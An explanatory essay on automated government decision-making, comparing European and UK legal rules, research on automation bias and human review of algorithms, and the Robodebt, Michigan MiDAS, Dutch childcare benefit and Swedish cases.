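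British authorities have had to apply the new test without final guidance. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The consultation closed in May, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. But on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect until 2027. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

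### Oversight by design: the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of a system, whoever makes the final decision. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer link this bias to the risk that officials stop using the discretion the law gives them.

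The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, granting, reducing or reclaiming those benefits, and examining asylum, visa and residence applications. It does not include ordinary tax assessment. AI that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it profiles people. AI that summarized the tenant's file might therefore be exempt, while a model that estimated her income to help decide the claim probably would not be.

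Software that only executes rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act, so the Act and Finland's law overlap little. Finland allows full automation with such software, which Article 14 doesn't cover. Article 14 is mainly about learned systems, which Finnish authorities may use to advise officials but not to decide alone.

Article 14 requires that someone be able to intervene, but it doesn't set a level of automation for benefits or require an official to approve each refusal. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed this and the other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as benefits.

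### Bright lines or flexible tests?

After an inquiry into the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme, Australia's government faced the choice between these designs when it consulted in late 2024 on a general legal framework for automated decisions. One option is a bright-line rule, which people can apply without much judgement, such as Finland's requirement that a person write the system's rules in advance. A programmer knows what such a rule forbids, and a tenant's adviser can check whether the office has published its decision to introduce the system.

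Bright lines can also encourage token review. The German and Finnish procedure rules cover only full automation, so an office might avoid them by having an official click "approve". This could leave the tenant worse off, because a fully automated refusal in Finland comes with documented rules, a notice that software decided and a guaranteed review by a person. A refusal approved by an official would not come with this particular set of safeguards, even if she spent only five seconds on it. Finland's wording gives some protection against this, because a decision falls outside the rules only if a person reviews it as well as approves it.

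The tests in Article 22 and the UK Act deal directly with the five-second click, but they make it harder for people to know their rights, because the tenant can't see how long the official spent on her claim. Offices are unsure too. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports uncertainty about the scope of the rules and evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. The regulator had not finished its guidance at that point, so practice may become more consistent.

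The objection about uncertainty is weaker than it seems, because bright-line tests are also uncertain in borderline cases. German scholars already find full and partial automation hard to tell apart. A legislature can state clearly who must write the rules, what a notice must contain and who must decide an appeal, but whether an official really considered a case will always depend on evidence.

Lawmakers could give people the same clear safeguards whether software proposes a decision or makes it, so that an office couldn't avoid them by having an official approve proposals without review. Canada's directive partly does this by covering systems that only make recommendations. Where it still matters whether an official was meaningfully involved, it would be fairer to make the office prove it, because the office has logs showing which records the official opened and whether the official could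 change the result, while the person affected has only the decision letter.

### The tenant's claim under each regime

The table covers a claim that contains no sensitive data. In every row except the last, software applying written rules proposes or issues the refusal. In EU countries, Article 22 applies alongside the national rules.

| Regime | May software refuse the claim alone? | Does a token click by an official change the position? | Main protection for the tenant |
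|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a (if housing benefit were outside social law) | Only if another law permits it and there is no discretion or margin of appreciation | Possibly, since the rule covers only full automation | The legislature has to approve automation |
| Germany, Social Code | Yes, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case | Possibly, for the same reason | The office must consider relevant facts she provides |
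| Finland | Yes, if no individual judgement is needed or an official has already made it | Probably not, since a person must review as well as approve | Free review by a person, and notice that software decided |
| Sweden | Yes | No, since both routes are lawful | Usually a chance to comment before the decision, and reasons afterwards |
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Only under an exception, normally a law with suitable safeguards | No | Safeguards in the authorising law |
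| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, with safeguards | No | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| EU, Article 14 of the AI Act (a learned model, from December 2027) | Article 14 doesn't forbid it | No, since the design duties apply either way | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |

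## Does an official who reviews the machine's output keep control?

Several of these laws depend on whether an official could really have changed a decision. In the housing office, the machine's proposal to refuse the tenant appears on the official's screen with one button to approve it and another to reject it. She has the legal authority to press either, but she controls the outcome only if she usually notices when a proposal is wrong, and an office can't assume that she does.

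### How a review goes wrong

Suppose the software has again taken last month's wage as the tenant's normal income. The official has 120 proposals to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. Comparing a year of wage records would take most of that time. She can do it for a few claims a day, but she has to guess which ones, and she has little reason to pick this one because it looks ordinary.

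The official's screen shows only an income, a limit and a recommendation to refuse that is consistent with them. That consistency may reassure her, but it only shows that the software compared the two numbers correctly. The wage history that would reveal the error in the income figure is in another system.

If she has doubts anyway, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. She can approve the refusal with one click, but to reject it she has to type a reason and, in some offices, get a supervisor's signature. Rejecting it is also a personal risk, because a mistake would be her own, whereas she could blame the software for a wrong approval.

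After a few years of this, she has less practice at working out a normal income herself. A manual check then takes her longer, which makes the shortage of time worse. Colleagues who joined after the software arrived may never have learned to do a manual check.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a similar situation in which an invented human resources employee rates job applicants with software whose limits nobody has properly explained to her. Her managers strongly encourage her to use it and she has little time, so she relies on it even for cases it doesn't suit. They argue that with different training, incentives and time limits, she would spend more time evaluating candidates independently, which suggests that her managers cause much of the problem and could fix it.

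Lowering the level of automation doesn't necessarily help. In *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, Van Rooy (2024) expects that even when software only offers options, people will lean towards the first one they see or one that matches their existing beliefs. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but the pull of the first option, known as anchoring, could easily affect the tenant's claim. An official who sees "refuse" at the top of a list may start from refusal and look for reasons to depart from it.

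### Too much trust, too little, and selective trust

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, which means following a machine despite other evidence. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong recommendation and ignores information that contradicts it.

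The official would make a commission error if she approved the refusal of the tenant's claim even though the employer's letter about the extra shifts was in the file. She would make an omission error if the software proposed granting another tenant's claim and she missed his second job because no warning appeared on the screen.

People who have seen a machine make mistakes may also distrust it when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, automation bias appears mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, such as a disease or a fault in an aircraft. Aversion appears mostly in predictions of what people will do, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court. The tenant's normal income is partly a fact about her past wages and partly a forecast, so either could occur. Complex tasks and time pressure seem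 to increase automation bias, while having to answer to others for a decision seems to reduce it.

An official can also follow the software's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the claimant, which is called selective adherence. Experiments in the Netherlands tested for this separately from automation bias. In the test for automation bias, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they may have trusted both too much.

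In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find selective adherence when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare-benefit affair. They suggested that the affair had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the affair's effect might fade as people forget about it.

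American judges have shown related patterns in real cases. A study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, human errors had made some sentencing recommendations too low or too high. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were too harsh.

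Selective adherence is hard to see in a single file. Suppose the software proposes to refuse two tenants with similar wages. The official checks one tenant's wage history because his explanation sounds believable to her, and approves the other refusal without checking. She signs both decisions, and both may look reasonable. An inspector would need to compare many of her decisions to find out whether she checks refusals more often for some groups than for others.

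### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned field test. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20.

For each child in a report, the tool predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest of these scores. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also labels investigation of the report "mandatory". A worker can still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

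The fault made some scores wrong. Some database queries returned zero when the records contained other values, and information about the adults in a case could also change later. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what workers did. They analyzed 11,802 reports, after excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

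| Group of reports | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, both before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, with the tool | 71% |
| Screen said "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen said "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other displayed scores of 11–15 | About 30% |

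The tool led the workers to investigate more of the reports with the highest scores. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, probably because the agency already investigated as many reports as it had resources for. But the workers still decided against a third of the "mandatory" investigations, and did so more often when the label was a mistake.

The call workers were particularly good at noticing risks that the score had missed. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated about twice as many of those whose scores should have been higher as of the others. The social workers who visited these families accepted more than half of them for services, compared with 15 percent of the other families they visited in that range. This suggests the risks the call workers had noticed were real.

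When the score was too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that workers recognised the error, except among the highest scores. This matters for the tenant because the error in her case also counts against her. Call workers may have good reason to act on a doubtful warning, since failing to protect a child can be far worse than an unnecessary visit. Some benefits officials, by contrast, may be more afraid of paying too much than too little.

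The figures also leave some doubt about what the workers achieved. The "correct" score, which the tool would have displayed without the fault, is still only a prediction. The 57 percent doesn't show how many unnecessary visits the false labels caused, because workers might have investigated many of those families anyway. A lack of staff may explain some overrides, but it wouldn't by itself explain why workers overrode the mistaken labels more often.

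The study found no sign of the selective pattern seen in Kentucky. After workers began using the tool, they investigated slightly fewer reports about black children and slightly more about white children. Among reports whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the investigation rate did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty.

The workers seem not to have noticed the fault itself, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have if the screen had shown the values behind each score. Workers corrected many individual cases, but the faulty queries went on producing wrong scores for others, so they had much more control over the case in front of them than over the system.

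### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of a machine's proposals that officials change. In Poland's employment service the rate was below 4 percent, according to the review by Putri and Syahrina, while call workers in Allegheny County overrode 34 percent of the "mandatory" labels. The two rates measure different things, because the Allegheny figure covers only the highest-scoring reports and the workers also had to consider information the tool did not assess, such as what the caller had said.

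The Polish officials may have stopped thinking about their cases, but their low override rate doesn't prove it, because officials would also override very little if the software were nearly always right. A high rate wouldn't prove careful review either. In the invented example below, housing software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Proposals overridden | Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals changed by mistake | Errors left |
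|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Official A | 39 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Official B | 39 | 39 | 0 | 11 |

Both officials override 3.9 percent of the machine's outputs, but official B removes most of the errors, while official A barely changes the number of errors.

Let *p* be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that the official corrects, and *f* the share of right proposals that she changes by mistake. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if the official corrects more errors than she introduces, which means *p* × *d* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*.

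Official A corrects 40 percent of the wrong proposals and spoils only 2 percent of the right ones, but her mistakes nearly cancel out her corrections because there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one. If the software improved until only 20 proposals in 1,000 were wrong and she worked as before, her review would add errors overall, because she would correct 8 proposals and spoil about 20.

Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally bad. If official A's corrections stop wrongful refusals, and her mistakes only delay a few payments by a day, her work may still be worthwhile. To know whether its officials are in control, an office therefore has to check which proposals they change and whether those changes are right.

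### The case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can do this effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

Green thinks this does more harm than wasting the reviewers' time. A ministry might never get permission to let error-prone software refuse benefits alone, but the same software seems acceptable if the ministry promises that an official will approve each refusal, even though it is no more accurate. The review requirement gives a false sense of security and helps the ministry adopt a system it should have improved or abandoned.

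It also makes blame easier to shift. Suppose the press discovers that the office has wrongly refused hundreds of tenants. The supplier says that its software only made recommendations, and the ministry says that officials took every decision. That leaves the blame with the official, the only person named on the letters, even though she had four minutes for each claim and no wage history on her screen.

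Loi and Spielkamp explain why blaming the human resources employee wouldn't achieve accountability. In their account, an accountable person is responsible for a decision, can and must give reasons for it, and may face sanctions. She can truthfully say that the software seemed the best way to rank the candidates, but that answer isn't good enough, because she doesn't know that the software is unsuitable for this job. Punishing her won't produce a better answer, and the managers who set her training and time limits may not have to explain themselves.

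Mitrou and colleagues hold that people always remain accountable for automated decisions and should therefore have enough authority to control the system. If the housing office's official signs the refusals but can't correct the income figure, the office has made the official accountable without giving them that authority.

Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight as an alternative to human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show empirically that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

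For the housing office, this would mean testing officials on realistic claims before relying on them to catch errors. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. Under Green's approach, a department would also have to show that this person improves the decisions. If the test went badly, the office could redesign the review, improve the software or keep the old procedure. Green's argument doesn't support full automation, because removing an ineffective reviewer wouldn't make an unsafe algorithm safer.

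Institutional oversight could fail in some of the same ways as the official's review. Members of a public committee may have only an afternoon to read a long report that the agency wrote, and no independent access to the data. They may also find it easier to approve the system than to explain why they want to stop it. Approval in advance doesn't help the tenant if her problem comes from an unusual month that nobody considered when testing the software, so someone still has to look at her case.

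De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about human review. They acknowledge that people with decision-support tools often decide no better than people without them, and that this has led some to call for full automation. But in Allegheny County, full automation would have let the wrong scores take effect with no one to correct them.

The hotline study is good evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but a weaker objection to Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. Results from one hotline don't show that a benefits office with less time and fewer records would do as well.

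### Making review more effective

Based on their analysis and discussions with county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the call workers did fairly well. The workers could still open the original data, which was correct even when the tool had miscalculated its inputs, and they had time to look at it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so they don't know how much each mattered.

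The housing office can give its officials the wage records and enough time to read them. Experience is harder to preserve, because every year fewer officials will remember working without the software. To help preserve it, the office could send officials a random sample of claims without the software's recommendation, which would also serve as the experiment that Hermstrüwer proposed.

The Allegheny tool gave a score without an explanation, which may also have helped, because workers who want to know the reason for a high score have to look at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers shown a summary of the reasons might have found the fault sooner, or might have trusted the summary and never opened the records. They also cite research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct.

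Language models make this question more pressing because they can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. An official who reads that "the claimant's most recent income exceeds the limit" may feel that she has checked the claim. The Allegheny workers saw a number in 2016 and 2017, so their behavior is weak evidence about how officials treat a page of text. An office that uses a language model could at least link each statement to its source record and require the official to open the record that decides the case.

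The office could also have the official decide before she sees the software's advice. She could enter her own figure for the tenant's normal income, and only then would the screen show the software's. She can't anchor on a figure she hasn't seen, and she stays in practice. If the two figures differ, she and the office know to check that part of the claim. But she has to do the whole job herself, so the office might limit this to a random sample of claims or to the income figure alone. Green discusses earlier research on deciding first. Even a good result in a short experiment wouldn't show that officials still make careful first estimates after a year.

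Seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong proposals for invented claims, are better for measuring a review than for improving it. The office mixes them into the official's normal work, counts how many she catches, and makes sure none leads to a real letter. The fault in Allegheny County in effect ran such a test by accident, by showing workers wrong scores about real families. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would have been unethical to show workers wrong scores about real children in a randomised trial.

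The office needs a fair number of seeded errors to learn much. If officials catch 4 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). If they catch 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 percent. The invented claims also have to resemble the software's real mistakes. Spotting a refusal with a missing name is easy, and doesn't show whether the official would notice one unusual month of wages.

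A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers don't miss the same errors. Suppose each official misses 60 percent of the wrong proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 36 percent. If both read the same faulty summary, they may miss the same 60 percent, and the second review will catch nothing more. To avoid this, the second official should work from the original records without seeing the first official's decision.

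In Allegheny County, the second reviewer was a supervisor, whose approval workers needed only to override a "mandatory" label. This made it harder to override the tool than to follow it. That may be right for child protection, where the county wanted workers to investigate the highest scores, but in the housing office the same design would favour refusals. The office could instead require a second signature only for refusals, or a short reason for both refusals and grants. The reason should mention a particular record, such as "payslips for March to May checked", because officials would soon start pasting in anything more general.

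Monitoring overrides can help the office use these individual reviews to check the whole system. The office should record what the official changed and why, then compare these records with appeals and a rechecked sample of approved claims. Separate figures for different groups of claimants could reveal selective adherence. A sudden rise in overrides for one type of claim could reveal a software fault, such as a query that returns zero for everyone with two employers.

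The office should not turn the override rate into a target. Officials will approve doubtful refusals if managers want a low rate, or change harmless details if managers want a high one. In the earlier example, officials A and B would receive the same mark, although one left more than four times as many errors as the other.

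## At what level of automation did the known failures occur?

Agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to decide debt and fraud cases without an official's review, and wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people. In the Netherlands, officials did review the cases, but the tax authority still drove families into ruin. Comparing the three cases may help show how much of the harm came from the level of automation and how much from bad law, bad data or appeals that didn't work.

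### Robodebt: a yearly average in place of fortnightly pay

Australians on certain benefits had to report their income every fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared these reports with the tax office's figures, which were based on what employers reported. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers used to manually review only the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, about 20,000 a year.

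The new scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. If the numbers differed, the software automatically raised a debt, which the person had to disprove. People who had left the benefit system had to agree to repay in instalments, and could face debt collectors or lose a tax refund if they didn't respond.

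The software therefore gathered the data, checked the conditions, made the decision and started recovering the debt. This puts the scheme at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. Officials could still handle objections, but nobody had to review a case before the software created a debt.

Suppose a student works full-time for half the year and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400. The software spreads her yearly total of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. It then calculates that the department overpaid her by A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed the benefit, and issues a demand for A$3,900, although she owes nothing.

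Income averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later inquiry explains that many people on benefits don't work standard hours, and that students' work follows the academic year, which doesn't match the tax year. The housing office made the reverse mistake when it treated the tenant's income in one unusual month as her normal income.

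Published figures for the number of people affected vary, partly because they measure different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The department wrongfully recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

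The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the summary in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

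The government had hoped to save billions of dollars. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back, and made a net loss of about A$565 million. Evidence from the inquiry then led the claimants to reopen the class action. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval, which would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them.

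### MiDAS: findings of fraud without an official

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The US$47 million system went online in 2013. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight, and it ran that way for almost two years. Like Robodebt, it belongs at level 7 or above.

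Its task was harder than Robodebt's because a debt depends on how much someone earned, but fraud also depends on what the claimant knew and intended. If an employer's records disagree with a claim, the claimant may have lied or misread the form, or the employer may have entered the wrong week. Under the criteria discussed earlier, this work varies a lot between cases, and people can't fully describe it in advance.

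MiDAS often accused people of fraud without having all the information it needed to decide whether they had committed it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites state records that point to a major fault in importing data.

In the system's first two years, the agency charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), an article about the state's newer plans for food assistance. The agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them in benefits. A later review of about 22,000 fraud cases found no fraud in 93 percent of them, or about 20,500 cases.

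The error rate is well documented, but who measured it is less clear. Route Fifty credits the state's Auditor General. The Associated Press (2017), in a story about a separate audit, mentions a review made public in December 2016 but doesn't name the reviewer. The 93 percent figure applies only to fraud findings the computer made by itself. It doesn't show how often MiDAS was wrong about ordinary claims, or how much real fraud it missed.

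In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, but this did not solve the problem for people trying to defend themselves. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors were still telling the agency to explain better why it had accused someone of fraud. A claimant who doesn't know which job or week is in question can't tell which payslip to look for.

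Appeals were also slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports a backlog of more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of the cases that didn't involve fraud. People who appeal tend to have stronger cases than people who don't, so this isn't an error rate for all decisions, but an agency that loses most of its hearings has good reason to examine its software. An advocate complained that people in fraud cases took time off work and travelled to hearings, then learned on arrival that the case had been dismissed.

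The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid US$20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, about nine years after MiDAS went online. It also awarded a US$78 million contract to replace the system. In the meantime, auditors found a programming error that, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, led the agency to set fraud penalties too low about half the time and may have left US$840 million unassessed.

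### The Dutch affair: a person in the loop

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Software gave claims a risk score, and officials reviewed the claims it selected. Because of this human review, the decision step was no higher than level 4 on the ten-level scale. But the selection was fully automated, since no official chose which families to investigate.

Much of the harm came from what the authority did after the review. It treated many parents as fraudsters. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the law, it could demand back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the family's own share of the childcare bill. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and compensation has cost the state billions of euros.

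Automation bias alone therefore does not explain the Dutch affair well. Some officials may have trusted the score too much, or followed it more readily when it fitted a stereotype. But an official who ignored the score, read the whole file and found a real shortfall of a few hundred euros could still have sent a ruinous demand, because the authority believed the law required it.

In February 2024, a parliamentary committee presented its report on Dutch fraud policy from 1992 to 2021, whose title means "Blind to people and the law". The report concludes that all three branches of the state had been blind in a hardened political and social climate. According to the broadcaster EO, the committee held parliament partly responsible because parliament had passed bad laws that led to the harsh policy.

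Each branch of government might have stopped the harm that another had started. In a speech marking the report, published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the speaker recalled that people became "fraudsters" overnight, that nobody acted on the warning signs, and that fighting the system was practically hopeless from the start. In January 2021, after an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch government had already called the affair a black page in its history. The second inquiry took another three years to establish how it could have happened.

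### How one error spreads

A misreading in the code can affect every case, not just one official's, as with the Dutch student grants software. In a housing office where 100 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year, such an error could affect up to 100,000 tenants instead of 1,000. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission called the Australian system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

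A single fault causes roughly *n* × *q* × *t* wrong decisions, where *n* is the number of decisions a month, *q* is the share of those decisions that are wrong because of the fault, and *t* is the number of months before somebody corrects it. For the cases in the Michigan review, *n* × *q* was around 900, so each month the fault went uncorrected added about 900 false accusations.

Automation usually increases *n*. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt raised unlawful debts against an average of more than 90,000 people a year. The department no longer limited itself to the files with the strongest signs of overpayment, so *q* probably rose too.

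Weak channels for complaints increase *t*. An appeal normally corrects one person's case without changing the code. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal decisions that struck down income averaging. Claimants who won no longer owed the debt, but the software kept averaging the incomes of everyone who hadn't appealed.

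To address this gap, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security. Later claimants could then rely on earlier successful cases. The Commission also wanted frontline staff to have better ways to report problems, since they may hear the same complaint from dozens of people before any tribunal rules on it.

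Independent watchdogs didn't shorten the delay either. According to the Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal presented no real hindrance to the scheme. The preface also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, so a formula for delay shouldn't imply that everyone was simply slow to notice.

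Uniform errors can be easier to undo. Because the same method had produced all the averaged debts, Australia could reduce them to zero together. Michigan had to review its fraud findings to learn which were false, since some of the accused had committed fraud. In the Dutch affair, officials had made individual decisions over many years, so the state couldn't have worked out what it owed each family with a single correction to the software.

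### High automation without a scandal in Sweden

These failures became famous because they were unusually bad, so they can't show how often highly automated systems fail. Sweden is a useful comparison because its national auditors examined three systems that decide very large numbers of cases with no official involved (Riksrevisionen, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*, 2020).

| Swedish decision, 2019 | Decisions | Share fully automated | What goes to an official |
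|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% of returns | Detected errors, free-text comments and risk-based checks |
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | Every full or partial refusal, and unclear cases |
| Driving licence permits | 353,000 | 56% | Any irregularity, such as certain diagnoses or a criminal record |

None of the three agencies had found a programming error in these systems that led to wrong decisions. The auditors concluded that citizens got faster decisions and that equal treatment and predictability had improved to some extent, because every case went through the same automatic checks. Staff interviews support the finding on equal treatment, but the agencies had not analysed it.

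Some design choices reduce the risk of a failure like Robodebt. The tax agency fills in the return with figures from employers and banks before the taxpayer sees it, so she can correct a wrong figure before it becomes a tax bill. In the parental benefit system, software can grant an application but can't refuse one, so a fault in the code is more likely to overpay an applicant than to leave them without money.

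The agencies also use fixed rules to make decisions. The tax agency had a learning system that sorted taxpayers' written comments, but it only passed each comment to a suitable official. Robodebt used fixed rules too, so fixed rules can't fully explain Sweden's better record.

The auditors were much less satisfied with how the agencies checked the results. *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the English summary of the Swedish National Audit Office's report, warns of "far too limited follow-up" of whether automated decisions were correct. The tax agency relied on testing its software beforehand, and its random checks left out returns that taxpayers had approved without changes. The transport agency stopped sampling fully automated decisions in 2018 because it had never found an error that way. The social insurance agency removed automated decisions from its internal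 checks in mid-2020 and had not yet introduced the targeted checks due to replace them by October.

The absence of reported coding errors is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, especially for errors in people's favor. A parent who doesn't get her money will probably complain, but one who is paid too much may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet. In a 2016 pilot study, the social insurance agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10 percent of them, affecting 2 percent of the days it had paid for. The errors came from incorrect information that parents had reported, deliberately or not. The sample wasn't limited to automated decisions, so it can't show whether officials would have done better.

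In some cases the agency had also told its officials not to use their judgement. If the software sent an official a parental benefit case for one reason and she noticed a different risk, she was supposed to ignore that risk and rely on the system to flag the case again. This applied even to common errors that the system had no check for. The rule keeps treatment uniform, but it can require an official who is in the loop to let a suspected mistake through.

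### What would another level have changed?

The table compares the four cases. The level refers to the decision step on the ten-level scale.

| Case | Level | Main error | How a person could correct her case | What corrected the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 7 or above | An unlawful method treated average income as actual income | Disprove the debt, or go to a tribunal | Public pressure and litigation, after more than four years |
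| MiDAS | 7 or above until autumn 2015 | Fraud findings without the necessary facts | Appeal, with a long backlog and poor explanations | Staff checks from 2015, reforms in 2017 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | 4 or below, after automated selection | Harsh recovery rules and unfair suspicion | Object or go to court, with little hope | Political and legal change, followed by compensation |
| Swedish parental benefit | 7 or above for grants, lower for refusals | Wrong information from parents | Complain, or ask an official about a refusal | Limited checks, which auditors wanted the agency to expand |

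A lower level of automation would have made Robodebt much smaller. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officials would have needed more than 21 years to process the files of the 433,000 victims Shorten counted. But it would have protected people only by slowing decisions down, and correct decisions would have been delayed just as much. If the department had hired enough staff to approve 90,000 averaged debts a year and told them that an average counted as income, even a conscientious official would have checked only that the software had divided annual income by 26 correctly.

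The department could also have kept full automation and used different evidence. If the software had received each person's actual pay for each fortnight, it could have compared figures for the same period, and the student would never have got a letter. The unlawful method and the unsuitable data would have been faults at any level of automation. Removing the officials determined how many people those faults affected, and meant there was no official who might have objected.

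Reversing the burden of proof caused separate harm. A yearly income total can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so if the department had been required to prove its case, it would have needed to obtain payslips or drop the debt. Under Robodebt, the department instead expected recipients to find the records, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The Commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering such debts, and generally holding off recovery while a person disputes one. Either change would help recipients whether software or an official had raised the debt.

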